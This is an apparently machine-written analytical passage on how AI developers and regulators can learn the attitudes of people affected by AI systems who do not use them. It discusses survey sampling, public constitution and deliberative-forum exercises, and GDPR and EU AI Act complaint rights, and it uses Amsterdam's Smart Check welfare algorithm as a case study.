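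## Surveys and public panels as ways of asking non-users

Affected non-users have to be found before their attitudes can be surveyed. A developer can email its users, but it has no list of the people those users have asked its AI about. Most of those people can't come forward because they don't know that anyone asked about them.

### Three places to look

A sampling frame is the list or procedure from which survey researchers draw a sample. For people screened by software, the best frame is usually the deployer's records. An employer has its applicants' names and email addresses, and perhaps their scores, so a researcher with access could draw a random sample of everyone the software scored, including people who never suspected that software was involved.

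The records leave out applicants who gave up halfway through the assessment and people who never applied because they had heard that a machine would reject them. Those who did apply may flatter a company they still hope to work for, so an outside body should ask the questions. The employer also has to agree to open its records, which it has little reason to do if it fears a lawsuit like *Mobley*.

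No such records exist for the former colleague. The developer may hold the conversation in which his name came up, but a name isn't enough to contact him. To reach him, the developer would have to search its users' private conversations, work out which person with that name the user meant, and reveal to him that someone had been asking about him. Asking for his views on privacy would therefore intrude on both his privacy and the user's.

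Another approach is to survey the general population and use screening questions to identify affected people. The questions should be about things respondents know. Most people can say whether they applied for a job online in the past two years, but not whether software scored them. A population survey can miss people who don't know that a system has affected them, and it can wrongly include others. Suppose 20 of 1,000 adults are affected non-users, and 16 of them say yes to a screening question. If 5% of the other 980 wrongly say yes, that adds 49 people, so about three-quarters of those who say yes are not affected non-users.

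The source of the sample also matters. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares a nationally representative sample with one from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. It reports that the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but was more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. A cheap online sample can therefore match the population on basic demographics and still contain too few people who avoid AI.

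Researchers can also recruit through communities, such as disability organisations or support groups for people whose photographs strangers have sexualised. This reaches people a random sample would almost never include, and who may talk more freely to someone their group has vouched for. It misses people with no connection to the group. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023), a study of how image models depict people who are not cisgender (whose gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth), surveyed 35 people, of whom 85% were trans and 71% nonbinary. But 30 of the 35 were white, 34 lived in North America, Europe or Australia, and all had some familiarity with AI. Such a survey can uncover objections that developers hadn't thought of, but it can't show how common they are.

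Some affected non-users have no community through which to recruit them. For example, the people described in chatbot profiles have nothing in common except that somebody asked a chatbot about them.

### Why a sample of 1,000 can be too small

Suppose a system seriously affects 2% of adults. A representative sample of 1,000 people will then contain about 20 of them. If a proportion *p* of *n* randomly chosen people accept a rule, the usual margin of error, at the 95% level, is:

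1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin is widest when *p* is one half. For all 1,000 people it is then about 3 points. For the 20 affected people it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 20), or about 22 points. If 10 of the 20 accepted the rule, acceptance among all seriously affected people could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. (The formula is only a rough guide with so few people, but a better one would not rescue the estimate.)

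A margin of error of 5 percentage points would require a sample of about 384 affected people. A survey that contacted adults at random would need to reach more than 19,000 to find that many.

Even if all 20 rejected the rule, they could lower acceptance across the whole sample by no more than 2 points, which is within the survey's margin of error. A developer could honestly report that 78% of the public accepted its rule, give or take 3 points, and still know almost nothing about what the people with most to lose from it think.

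The standard way to survey a small group is to oversample it, recruiting more of its members than its share of the population would supply. Researchers analyse the group separately, and weight its answers down to its actual share when they estimate the view of the whole population. Oversampling works well when people can say which group they belong to, but it is harder when membership depends on what a chatbot told somebody else, because people may not know that they belong.

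### The Michigan survey

Oliver Haimson and three colleagues at the University of Michigan compared attitudes to AI by surveying a nationally representative US sample and an oversample of trans, nonbinary and disabled people and racial minorities (Haimson, 2025, *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*). They asked whether respondents viewed AI positively, thought it would improve their lives or work, and expected to use it. The University of Michigan School of Information's press release, *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025), reports that 742 people took part. It calls the whole survey nationally representative, but by Haimson's account only part of the sample was.

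Nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes. Trans people were also significantly more negative than cisgender people, and disabled people more than nondisabled people, particularly if they were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions. ("Significantly" here means the differences were unlikely to be due to chance, not necessarily large.) Among cisgender respondents, women were more negative than men. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a paper on LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, cites a second study that also found more negative views among trans and nonbinary people.

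This may be partly because these groups have more experience of other people using AI on them. Haimson mentions facial recognition that misclassifies trans and nonbinary people, and diagnostic systems that can keep disabled people from the care they need. In The Advocate's *Can queer and trans folks trust AI?*, he also says that people often don't get to choose whether an employer or a hospital uses AI on them. The survey grew out of similar unease among trans people, who kept bringing up AI when his team asked them about augmented reality.

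But the survey had no question about whether an AI system had harmed the respondent, so it can't confirm this explanation, and one result counts against a simple version of it. Black respondents were more positive about AI than white respondents, even though researchers have documented racial bias in hiring software and surveillance. Haimson suggests that they may be hopeful about the technology despite the harm. So a developer can't infer a group's opinion of AI from how much AI has harmed it.

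The survey is good evidence that a sample with too few trans, nonbinary or disabled people could make attitudes to AI look more favourable than they are. It is weaker evidence about affected non-users, because a disabled person may use chatbots every day, and a nondisabled person who never uses them may be the subject of a false profile. Its questions were also about AI in general, and people can dislike AI while approving of a rule that protects privacy. Another Michigan survey was more specific. *Feeling unheard* (2025), from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports that minorities and disabled people were significantly less comfortable with software that is supposed to read emotions, in settings including health care and workplaces.

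### Asking about a conflict

A survey question about a value choice has to include the conflict between the values. Nearly everyone, if asked in a survey, will say that chatbots should respect privacy and that they should be helpful, but these answers don't help with the case of the colleague's profile, where the two conflict.

A better question describes one request, states what each side stands to gain or lose, and asks respondents to judge it from both positions. For example:

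> Someone gives an AI chatbot the full name of a former colleague, a private individual, and asks for a frank account of what the colleague is like, whether people can rely on them and what has gone wrong in their life. The account could help the user decide whether to trust the colleague. It could also contain mistakes or private details, and nobody will tell the colleague about it. The company that makes the chatbot has decided that the chatbot should write the account. (a) If you were the user, would you consider the company's decision right, wrong but tolerable, or unacceptable? (b) If you were the colleague, would you consider the company's decision right, wrong but tolerable, or unacceptable? You can answer "don't know" to either part.

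An answer of "wrong but tolerable" still counts as acceptance. A follow-up could ask whether a company should be making this decision at all.

More respondents will probably want the chatbot to help a woman who is afraid of the man she is asking about than one who is merely curious. Researchers can measure how much the reason matters by randomly giving respondents different versions of the scenario. They should also ask about the opposite rule, under which the chatbot refuses, because some people will call any decision by a well-known company tolerable.

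Another problem is that people like to appear consistent, so someone who has just approved of the profile as the asker may feel awkward about condemning it as the subject. To avoid this, researchers could give half the respondents part (b) first and compare only the first answers. With 1,000 respondents, each group would have 500 people, and the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a large difference.

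A third version could leave out which side the respondent is on, as in the veil-of-ignorance studies that Weidinger and Gabriel described to Nautilus. This version tests what people consider fair, while the two-position version shows how much their judgement depends on which side they are on.

None of these versions replaces asking people who have actually been affected. A respondent can imagine being the subject of a profile for half a minute, but she may not think of the month she would spend wondering why a landlord had turned her down. Still, if respondents' answers differ sharply between the two positions, the developer has a reason to pay for the harder task of finding people who have been affected.

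### What developers have asked the public

AI companies have run several exercises to gather public views on how their models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes one by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on another. Meta has held "community forums" with Stanford University, two of them on chatbots and AI agents. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers the first of these two, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* summarises the second.

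| Exercise | Participants | Did it include non-users? | Separate results for non-users? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, published October 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Only those who had read about and discussed generative AI | No |
| Meta and Stanford, October 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Yes, about 40% had never used a chatbot | Yes |
| Meta and Stanford, October 2024 | About 1,000 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa | The summary doesn't say | No |
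| OpenAI, published August 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Participants varied in how much they used AI | No |

"Non-user" in this table means someone who doesn't use chatbots. None of the four exercises was designed to find affected non-users, and the reports do not identify any.

#### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic wanted to see what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles for a model's constitution. A survey company recruited participants to match US adults on age, gender, income and region, but could not match them on race because its tools did not track it.

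Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on them by choosing agree, disagree or pass. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything that could not serve as a training principle. For example, the researchers dropped a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so.

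The researchers chose among the 275 statements using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups whose members voted alike. It then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. A cutoff of 0.723 produced a constitution with as many ideas as Anthropic's own.

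*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this was a kind of majority rule. That is a little unfair, because a statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other would score only 0.57 and fail, despite having a majority in both. But the formula protects only minorities large enough for the software to treat as a group. Suppose 1,000 participants form two equal groups, one of which includes 20 people whom AI systems have seriously harmed. If all 20 reject a statement and 90% of everybody else accepts it, agreement is 90% in one group and 86.4% in the other. The score is about 0.78, which is high enough for the statement to go into the constitution.

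Huang and colleagues also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, because they were worried about privacy and did not want to claim to speak for particular groups. They grant that such an analysis could help ensure that marginalised people are represented. Both concerns are reasonable, but without the breakdown nobody can tell whether any group objected.

Under one principle in the finished constitution, the model should choose the response that "least invades privacy". Under the next, it should be as helpful to the user as possible. The two principles conflict in the case of the colleague's profile, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address trade-offs between principles and left them to the model. A thousand people therefore influenced the list of values, but nobody asked them about this conflict.

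The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine social categories in a standard test of bias, which matters to the people a model describes. The public's model was a research model, and according to Anthropic, Claude at the time relied on a constitution that its employees had put together. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. It has since published a new constitution, which it treats as the final authority on Claude's behaviour, so the earlier addition does not show that the exercise still influences Claude.

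#### OpenAI's rankings

OpenAI asked about particular responses instead of general principles. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. Participants had to be able to read English but could write their explanations in their own language. About a third lived in the United States.

The company then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

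The 80% figure measures agreement with a model's reading of the rules. OpenAI admits that the rules are open to interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied them. If so, some of the agreement may be due to the model having already learned what people like.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposals that came from these rankings into the Model Spec, postponed others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not check with the participants that the proposals reflected what they meant. It also says that public input is less likely to change rules with higher levels of authority. Its rule on private information has the highest level, so the rule that matters most to the colleague is among the least open to public input. That protects him from users who would like a franker chatbot, but it would make it equally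 hard for non-users to get stricter protection.

People who rank answers to a prompt tend to judge them as a user would. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants did not necessarily consider wider social effects, such as large-scale political persuasion, when they judged each response. Its staff considered those effects later, when they reviewed the proposals. So the data reflected the participants' attitudes, while OpenAI reviewed the interests of the people a model might persuade.

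#### The Meta and Stanford forums

The October 2023 forum is the only one of the four with separate results for people who don't use chatbots. Over a weekend, participants discussed 38 proposals in small groups over video and asked experts questions. They rated the proposals before and afterward on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). A control group answered the same surveys without joining the discussions.

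Chang and colleagues found that users and non-users mostly held similar views, though non-users were somewhat more cautious. The differences were largest in the United States. Before the discussions, support among American users was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than among non-users for two proposals: letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships, and letting people use chatbots to help with their relationships with other people. Since 59.5% of the American participants were users, a poll of users alone would have overstated support for these proposals by about 8 to 12 points.

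One of the proposals closely matches the situation of an affected non-user. It was that people should be able to use chatbots in their relationships with others "without the other person knowing they are AI-assisted". Before the discussions, participants' average support for this ranged from 2.7 in Spain to 4.4 in Brazil. Their average support for the same use when the other person knows ranged from 5.8 in Spain to 6.6 in Germany. Participants evidently cared about someone outside the conversation once the question mentioned that person, which supports the view that users are less selfish than their purchases suggest. But the question did not ask participants to imagine being that person.

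Most of the agenda was about users. The central question was which principles should guide AI's "engagement with users", and the proposals included remembering past conversations and giving edgy answers. The 2024 forum asked how AI agents should give users personalised experiences. Participants favoured agents that remember earlier conversations, respond to emotional cues and suit the local culture, especially with transparency and user controls. Such controls do nothing for non-users who have to deal with a user's agent, such as a plumber haggling with it over a price.

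The forums' effects are less clear. Neither the 2023 analysis nor the summary of the 2024 forum identifies a change to a model. Broxmeyer (2024), a governance director at Meta, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the company was publishing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them too. After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to disclose more about how it acted on the results, and the Stanford lab planned calls with past participants to explain Meta's response.

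All of these exercises did better than interviewing only a company's own users. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, notes that some attempts to involve people in AI design do this, often because they grew out of methods for improving products. A developer that interviewed 100,000 of its customers about their hopes and fears could learn a great deal about why they use the product and what might make them leave, but it would not hear from people who avoid the product. Meta's forum did include people who had never used a chatbot, and they sometimes disagreed with those who had.

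### Whether uninformed answers are worth having

A sceptic may reply that it hardly matters who answers if the respondents know little about the subject. Many people have never considered how a chatbot should treat a private individual. If a pollster asks, they will pick an answer to be polite or to finish the survey, and they might pick a different one next week.

The Anthropic exercise gives this objection some support. The researchers got more junk submissions when they tested it on people they had not screened for familiarity with generative AI. They therefore admitted only people who had both discussed generative AI with friends or family in the previous month and read about it in the news in the previous four months. They reasoned that this would not bias the sample much, since a March 2023 survey had found that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But having heard of ChatGPT is a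 much weaker requirement than having read about and discussed generative AI. The filter improved the data by excluding the people with the least contact with AI, who were probably also the least likely to use it.

The objection is strongest for questions that require technical knowledge, such as whether a model should rely on one kind of source or another. People don't need to know how a language model works to know whether they would mind if it gave a stranger an account of their divorce. They need to know that the account may be wrong and that they won't hear about it, which researchers can explain in a few sentences in the question. Researchers can also allow "don't know" as an answer and ask some respondents again two weeks later. If the answers to a question change at random, the researchers should discard them.

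Deliberative panels are a more thorough method. They give members of the public balanced information and time to argue, then ask what they think. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* explains the idea in terms close to the all-affected principle: people affected by a policy should have the right to communicate about its contents and understand the reasons for it.

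The better a panel informs its members, the less they resemble the people they represent. A panel that includes non-users to learn what they think may turn many of them into users. During the 2023 forum, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, a net increase equal to nearly three in ten of those who had not used one before. The share rose by between 7 and 12 points in the other three countries. The share who thought that AI had a positive impact also rose in all four countries, by 9 points in Spain and by between 4 and 5 points elsewhere.

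Participants were also unusual before they arrived. YouGov, a polling company, interviewed 16,344 people from its panels of volunteers. About a third were interested in the forum, and 1,545 (9.5% of those interviewed) took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and consider them generalisable to each country's population. But this weighting can't correct for having too many people who want to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. Comparing participants with the control group can't reveal this bias either, because its members had also said that they were interested. Pew found that 51% of US adults never used chatbots as late as February 2026, whereas only about 40% of the forum's American participants had never used one in 2023. This suggests that the forum attracted people who were fairly keen on technology.

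Discussion also pushed some people away from the companies' interests. Compared with the control group, Brazilian participants became less willing to let people use chatbots on someone who didn't know, by 0.73 points on the ten-point scale. In Germany the estimated effect was 0.45 points in the other direction, mainly because the control group became more opposed while the participants barely moved. With around 150 such comparisons across the four countries, chance alone would make seven or eight look significant, so the German result may well be a fluke.

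A survey measures what people think now, while a panel gives some idea of what they might think of a rule if they understood it and had heard the objections. The panel's result is useful to a developer that wants to choose a good rule. But a claim that the public accepts the rule is about what people think now, and most of them haven't spent a weekend with experts as the panel members did. If 50% of respondents to a representative survey and 70% of panel members accept a rule, the developer can say that acceptance might grow if people learned more, but not that 70% of the public accepts it.

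The small-group problem is also severe for panels. If a system seriously affects 2% of adults, about four in five randomly formed discussion groups of ten would include none of them. Members of those groups would have to guess what it is like to be affected, with nobody there who could correct them. Young warns that such forums risk diluting the concerns of the people with most at stake with the opinions of those with little. She would begin with the people a system is most likely to harm, and acknowledges that their input will not represent everybody.

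But a group made up only of people who have suffered from false profiles might overlook the woman who needs to know whether a new partner has been violent. An organiser could instead reserve perhaps a quarter of the places for people with direct experience of being profiled or screened, and put at least two in every discussion group so that nobody has to speak for all of them. Their votes shouldn't count towards an estimate of public opinion unless the organiser weights them down to their share of the population. The organiser would also need to report their answers before and after the discussion separately from everyone else's, since the unaffected majority could change their minds with good arguments or simply wear them down.

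## Complaints, legal objections and consultation of affected groups

People who object can use complaints and lawsuits to reach a developer that never asked for their views, whereas surveys and panels depend on somebody wanting to know what people think. Complaints and lawsuits also come mostly from people with something at stake, and a random sample of the public may include very few such people.

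### Why silence is weak evidence

People seldom complain about what they accept, so a complaint is good evidence that somebody rejects something, though not always a value choice. Arve Hjalmar Holmen objected to falsehoods about himself, which he would presumably have resented under any rule. A job applicant who joins a lawsuit may care more about compensation than about how the software works.

A lack of complaints shows acceptance only if, as Simmons required of silence, people know what is happening and can easily object. Suppose that 1,000 people would object to a chatbot's rule on profiles if they knew what it had done to them. If 30% of them know, 20% of those have a usable channel, and 10% of those act, the number of complaints is:

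1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 6

The developer sees six complaints and can't tell whether there are 1,000 objectors, of whom 0.6% complained, or only six, who all knew how to complain. At the 0.6% rate, 100 objectors would produce 0.6 complaints on average, and the chance of receiving none would be about 55% (0.994^100, if people act independently).

Comparing complaint counts between groups can be just as misleading. Users see the chatbot's answers and usually have a feedback button. If 90% of 1,000 dissatisfied users notice the problem, 90% of those have a way to complain and 10% of those use it, they produce 81 complaints. A developer that relied on complaint counts would conclude that users object more than 13 times as often as non-users, although both groups contain the same number of objectors.

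Trends in complaints are no more reliable. If the developer started telling people when somebody asked about them, and the share who knew rose from 30% to 90%, complaints from non-users would rise from 6 to 18 without anyone's attitude changing. A manager whose bonus depends on fewer complaints therefore has a reason not to tell people. Similarly, thousands of people joined Mobley's case against Workday after the court let lawyers notify applicants.

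The people with the most to lose may be the least willing to complain. Someone who needs next month's welfare payment may not want to annoy the office that pays it. So the content of complaints is more useful than their number. One well-documented complaint can reveal a fault that affects thousands of people, even if none of the others complain.

### European rules on objecting and being asked

European law gives affected people several ways to complain or object. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers organisations that process personal data. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds rights and duties specific to AI systems.

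Article 21 of the GDPR lets a person object, on grounds relating to her own situation, when an organisation processes her data for a public task or for its own legitimate interests. The organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers, or needs the data for legal claims. Her objection covers only her own data, so a company that received a thousand such objections would have to consider each one but would not have to reconsider its general rule.

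Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still contest the decision, give her point of view and demand that a human intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The article can therefore also apply to a company that only supplies scores.

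The GDPR comes closest to requiring consultation in Article 35(9). An organisation that plans to process personal data in a way that poses a high risk to people's rights must first assess the impact and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. It doesn't have to follow those views, and it can limit the consultation to protect commercial interests or security. But the organisation might hear objections while it can still change the design.

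Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers to carry out an assessment before using certain high-risk systems. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the harms those groups might suffer and what to do if the harms occur. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of those groups, but the article doesn't require it. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with such a system doesn't have to make this assessment.

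Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to think the Act has been broken can complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system's output for a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, explains that this right also covers decisions that involve a human, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover.

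#### A right to complain before a duty to tell

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems in employment, public benefits and similar areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the impact assessment in Article 27 and the duty in Article 26 to tell people that such a system is helping to make decisions about them.

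Articles 85 and 86 are in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. People therefore gained the right to complain 16 months before anyone has to tell them that they may have grounds for complaint. The right to an explanation may have little effect until then, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

AI systems already on the market in December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The complaints channel is incomplete. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only a limited number of member states had notified the European Commission of a single point of contact by the summer of 2026. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for chatbots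 whose maker also trained the underlying model, and it can act on complaints about them.

| Provision | What it gives affected people | Does it ask for their attitudes? | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 21 | An objection to the use of their data | Yes, about their own data | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Protection from some fully automated decisions, often with a chance to contest them | Yes, about their own case | May 2018 |
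| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Consultation on planned processing | Yes, where appropriate | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | An assessment of likely harm | No | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 85 | A complaint about a breach of the Act | No | August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a decision | No | August 2026, but probably of little use before December 2027 |

Complaints under the AI Act are about breaches of the law. If a chatbot's frank profile of a former colleague breaks no rule in the Act, the colleague can't use Article 85 to argue that the company should have chosen a stricter policy.

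The 2026 regulation gives people something close to a veto over realistic sexual images of themselves made with AI. From 2 December 2026 it prohibits AI systems that people can foreseeably use to make such images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards against this. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and no child's or parent's consent could make that lawful.

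### Smart Check in Amsterdam

When Amsterdam tried to screen welfare applications with an algorithm called Smart Check, it consulted affected people early, and they told it to stop. The city built and used the system, so there was no dispute about whether the developer or the deployer was responsible. The applicants were affected non-users, since they filled in a form and city staff ran the software.

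When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether the application should be investigated. Investigators can request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, which may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more applications with errors and save €2.4 million a year.

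#### How it scored applicants

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, including the applicant's earlier benefits, assets and number of addresses on file. Scores above 0.56 led to further investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city used a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature contributed to a score. It left out gender and nationality, but other features can be associated with them.

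The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city conceded that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

*Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes three steps after an application was flagged: one employee checked whether the case deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Because people made the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR would probably not have helped an applicant who thought the score was unfair.

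The city had to decide what counted as treating groups fairly, and this was a value choice. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show why it mattered:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

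Dutch applicants did worse on the share of flags that were wrong, and non-Dutch applicants did worse on every other measure. No adjustment could have equalised all four measures unless applications worth investigating were equally common in both groups. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, so that every group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. That is a reasonable choice, but someone who cared most about how likely a flag was to be correct would have chosen differently.

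#### What the Participation Council said

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on work and income. In late 2021, city staff presented Smart Check to the council, explained the data and the tests for bias, and answered questions. After two more meetings, the Participation Council advised the city in March 2022 to stop Smart Check.

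openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists the council's reasons. It considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of risk. It thought that processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate, and its letter put the share of fraudulent applications at only around 3%. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, told reporters: "We distrusted it from the start."

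The city removed age and some other features, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and then continued the experiment. This dealt with the complaint about year of birth but did little about the objection that the whole experiment was disproportionate, and the council stopped taking part.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may be right, but if applicants' representatives reject every version of a system, that is important information about whether applicants accept it, even though it doesn't help much in deciding which version to build.

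#### What the pilot found

In a trial on past applications, which had no consequences for anyone, the first model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. The city therefore reweighted the cases in the training data, and most of the difference disappeared. It also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

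The city then ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in the spring and summer of 2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. According to openresearch.amsterdam, however, Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

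Lighthouse Reports' account of performance is probably the safer one to rely on, because it rests on a breakdown of the results by group that anyone can inspect. But the city supplied those figures and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier ones. The pilot also replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two methods on the same applications. The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias changed direction.

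#### How it ended

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Hans de Zwart, a researcher advising the city, had recommended this earlier that month. The elected city council agreed on 17 April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

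By then the city had abolished the Participation Council. Its notice of the decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the system was not working properly. The city promises to set up a new arrangement and, until then, to consult organisations that represent the people concerned. The notice doesn't link the decision to Smart Check.

openresearch.amsterdam credits participation with a "crucial role" in the development phase, and says that the city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. That is true of the features that the city removed. On whether to run the pilot, however, the council had no influence, since the city went ahead against its advice. The urban planner Sherry Arnstein's ladder of participation, which Mushkani and colleagues apply to AI, counts consultation without a share of power as a form of tokenism. The term is a little harsh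 here, because the council's advice changed the model. But elected members of the city council had even less influence at that stage, since they learned of the pilot only in the month when it was due to begin.

Stopping Smart Check also returned applicants to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured. When reporters raised this with van der Vliet, she replied that the Participation Council had always said the existing process was discriminatory. Its rejection of the algorithm therefore did not mean that it accepted the existing process. A consultation that asks people to judge only the new system can miss their objections to the current one.

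### Unions and works councils

Workers whom AI may displace often have representatives with more power than Amsterdam's council had. A union can call a strike, and its members can vote on the resulting deal.

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under its agreement with the Hollywood studios, AI output does not count as literary or source material, so a studio can't use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit. A company must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require them to. The agreement did not ban studios from using AI.

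Members approved the contract by 8,435 votes to 90. The vote measured their attitudes and had real influence, since a majority against would have sent the negotiators back. But members voted on the whole contract, including pay and staffing, so a writer who thought the AI rules were too weak might still have voted yes. This makes it hard to infer approval of those rules from the result, just as it is hard for a developer to infer approval of its privacy rule from a subscription.

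The agreement binds studios, which are deployers, and doesn't govern the models' values, which suits a dispute about displacement. Union representation also has limits. The guild doesn't bargain for people who have yet to sell a script, for translators abroad, or for the illustrator who lost a café's business to an image model. A self-employed illustrator can't strike either, because they have many small customers and no employer.

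In Germany, all employees except senior managers can vote for a works council, whether or not they belong to a union. The council must agree before the employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to let a works council block staff from using ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not use those accounts to monitor them. A council can't forbid redundancies, but in larger firms it can usually obtain a plan that compensates people who lose their jobs.

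German employers also need the works council's consent to guidelines for selecting job applicants, and a 2021 law clarified that this applies even when AI helps draw them up. This gives applicants some protection, but it depends on council members whom they didn't elect and may compete with for jobs. The existing staff, who do elect the council, might be content with software that prefers candidates who resemble them.

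### Advocacy groups

Many affected non-users have neither a union nor a works council, so charities and campaign groups speak for them. Their authority to do so can vary widely. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can instruct a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, as noyb did for Holmen. That instruction authorises the organisation to act for that person, but not to report what other people think of chatbots. A membership association can hold a vote among its members, while a group funded by donations may not have consulted anyone, though its staff may know more about the harm than anyone else.

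Groups tend to attract the angriest people, so their opposition may be stronger than that of the people they speak for. Haimson found that Black Americans viewed AI more favourably than white Americans did. A civil rights group may be right that hiring software disadvantages Black applicants but wrong if it claims that most of them reject AI.

Advocacy groups provide better evidence of people's interests than of their attitudes. Fifteen council members could identify a discriminatory feature in Smart Check without a mandate, because their argument did not depend on how many people agreed with it. They would have needed a vote or a survey to show that most of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients wanted the city to stop.

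Groups also leave people out. Joining one requires time, confidence and usually a shared identity. Park writes in *Making AI Inclusive* that many people from historically exploited communities are wary of company-led efforts because others have profited from their data and labour before. The people who stay away may therefore object more strongly than those who take part. To represent people whom chatbots have profiled without their knowledge, a group has to guess what they would want.

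### Language models as stand-ins

If affected people are hard to find and tired of questions, a developer might ask a language model to answer as they would. Researchers have given models a description of a person, such as "a 58-year-old woman who has been out of work for two years", and compared the models' answers with those of real people.

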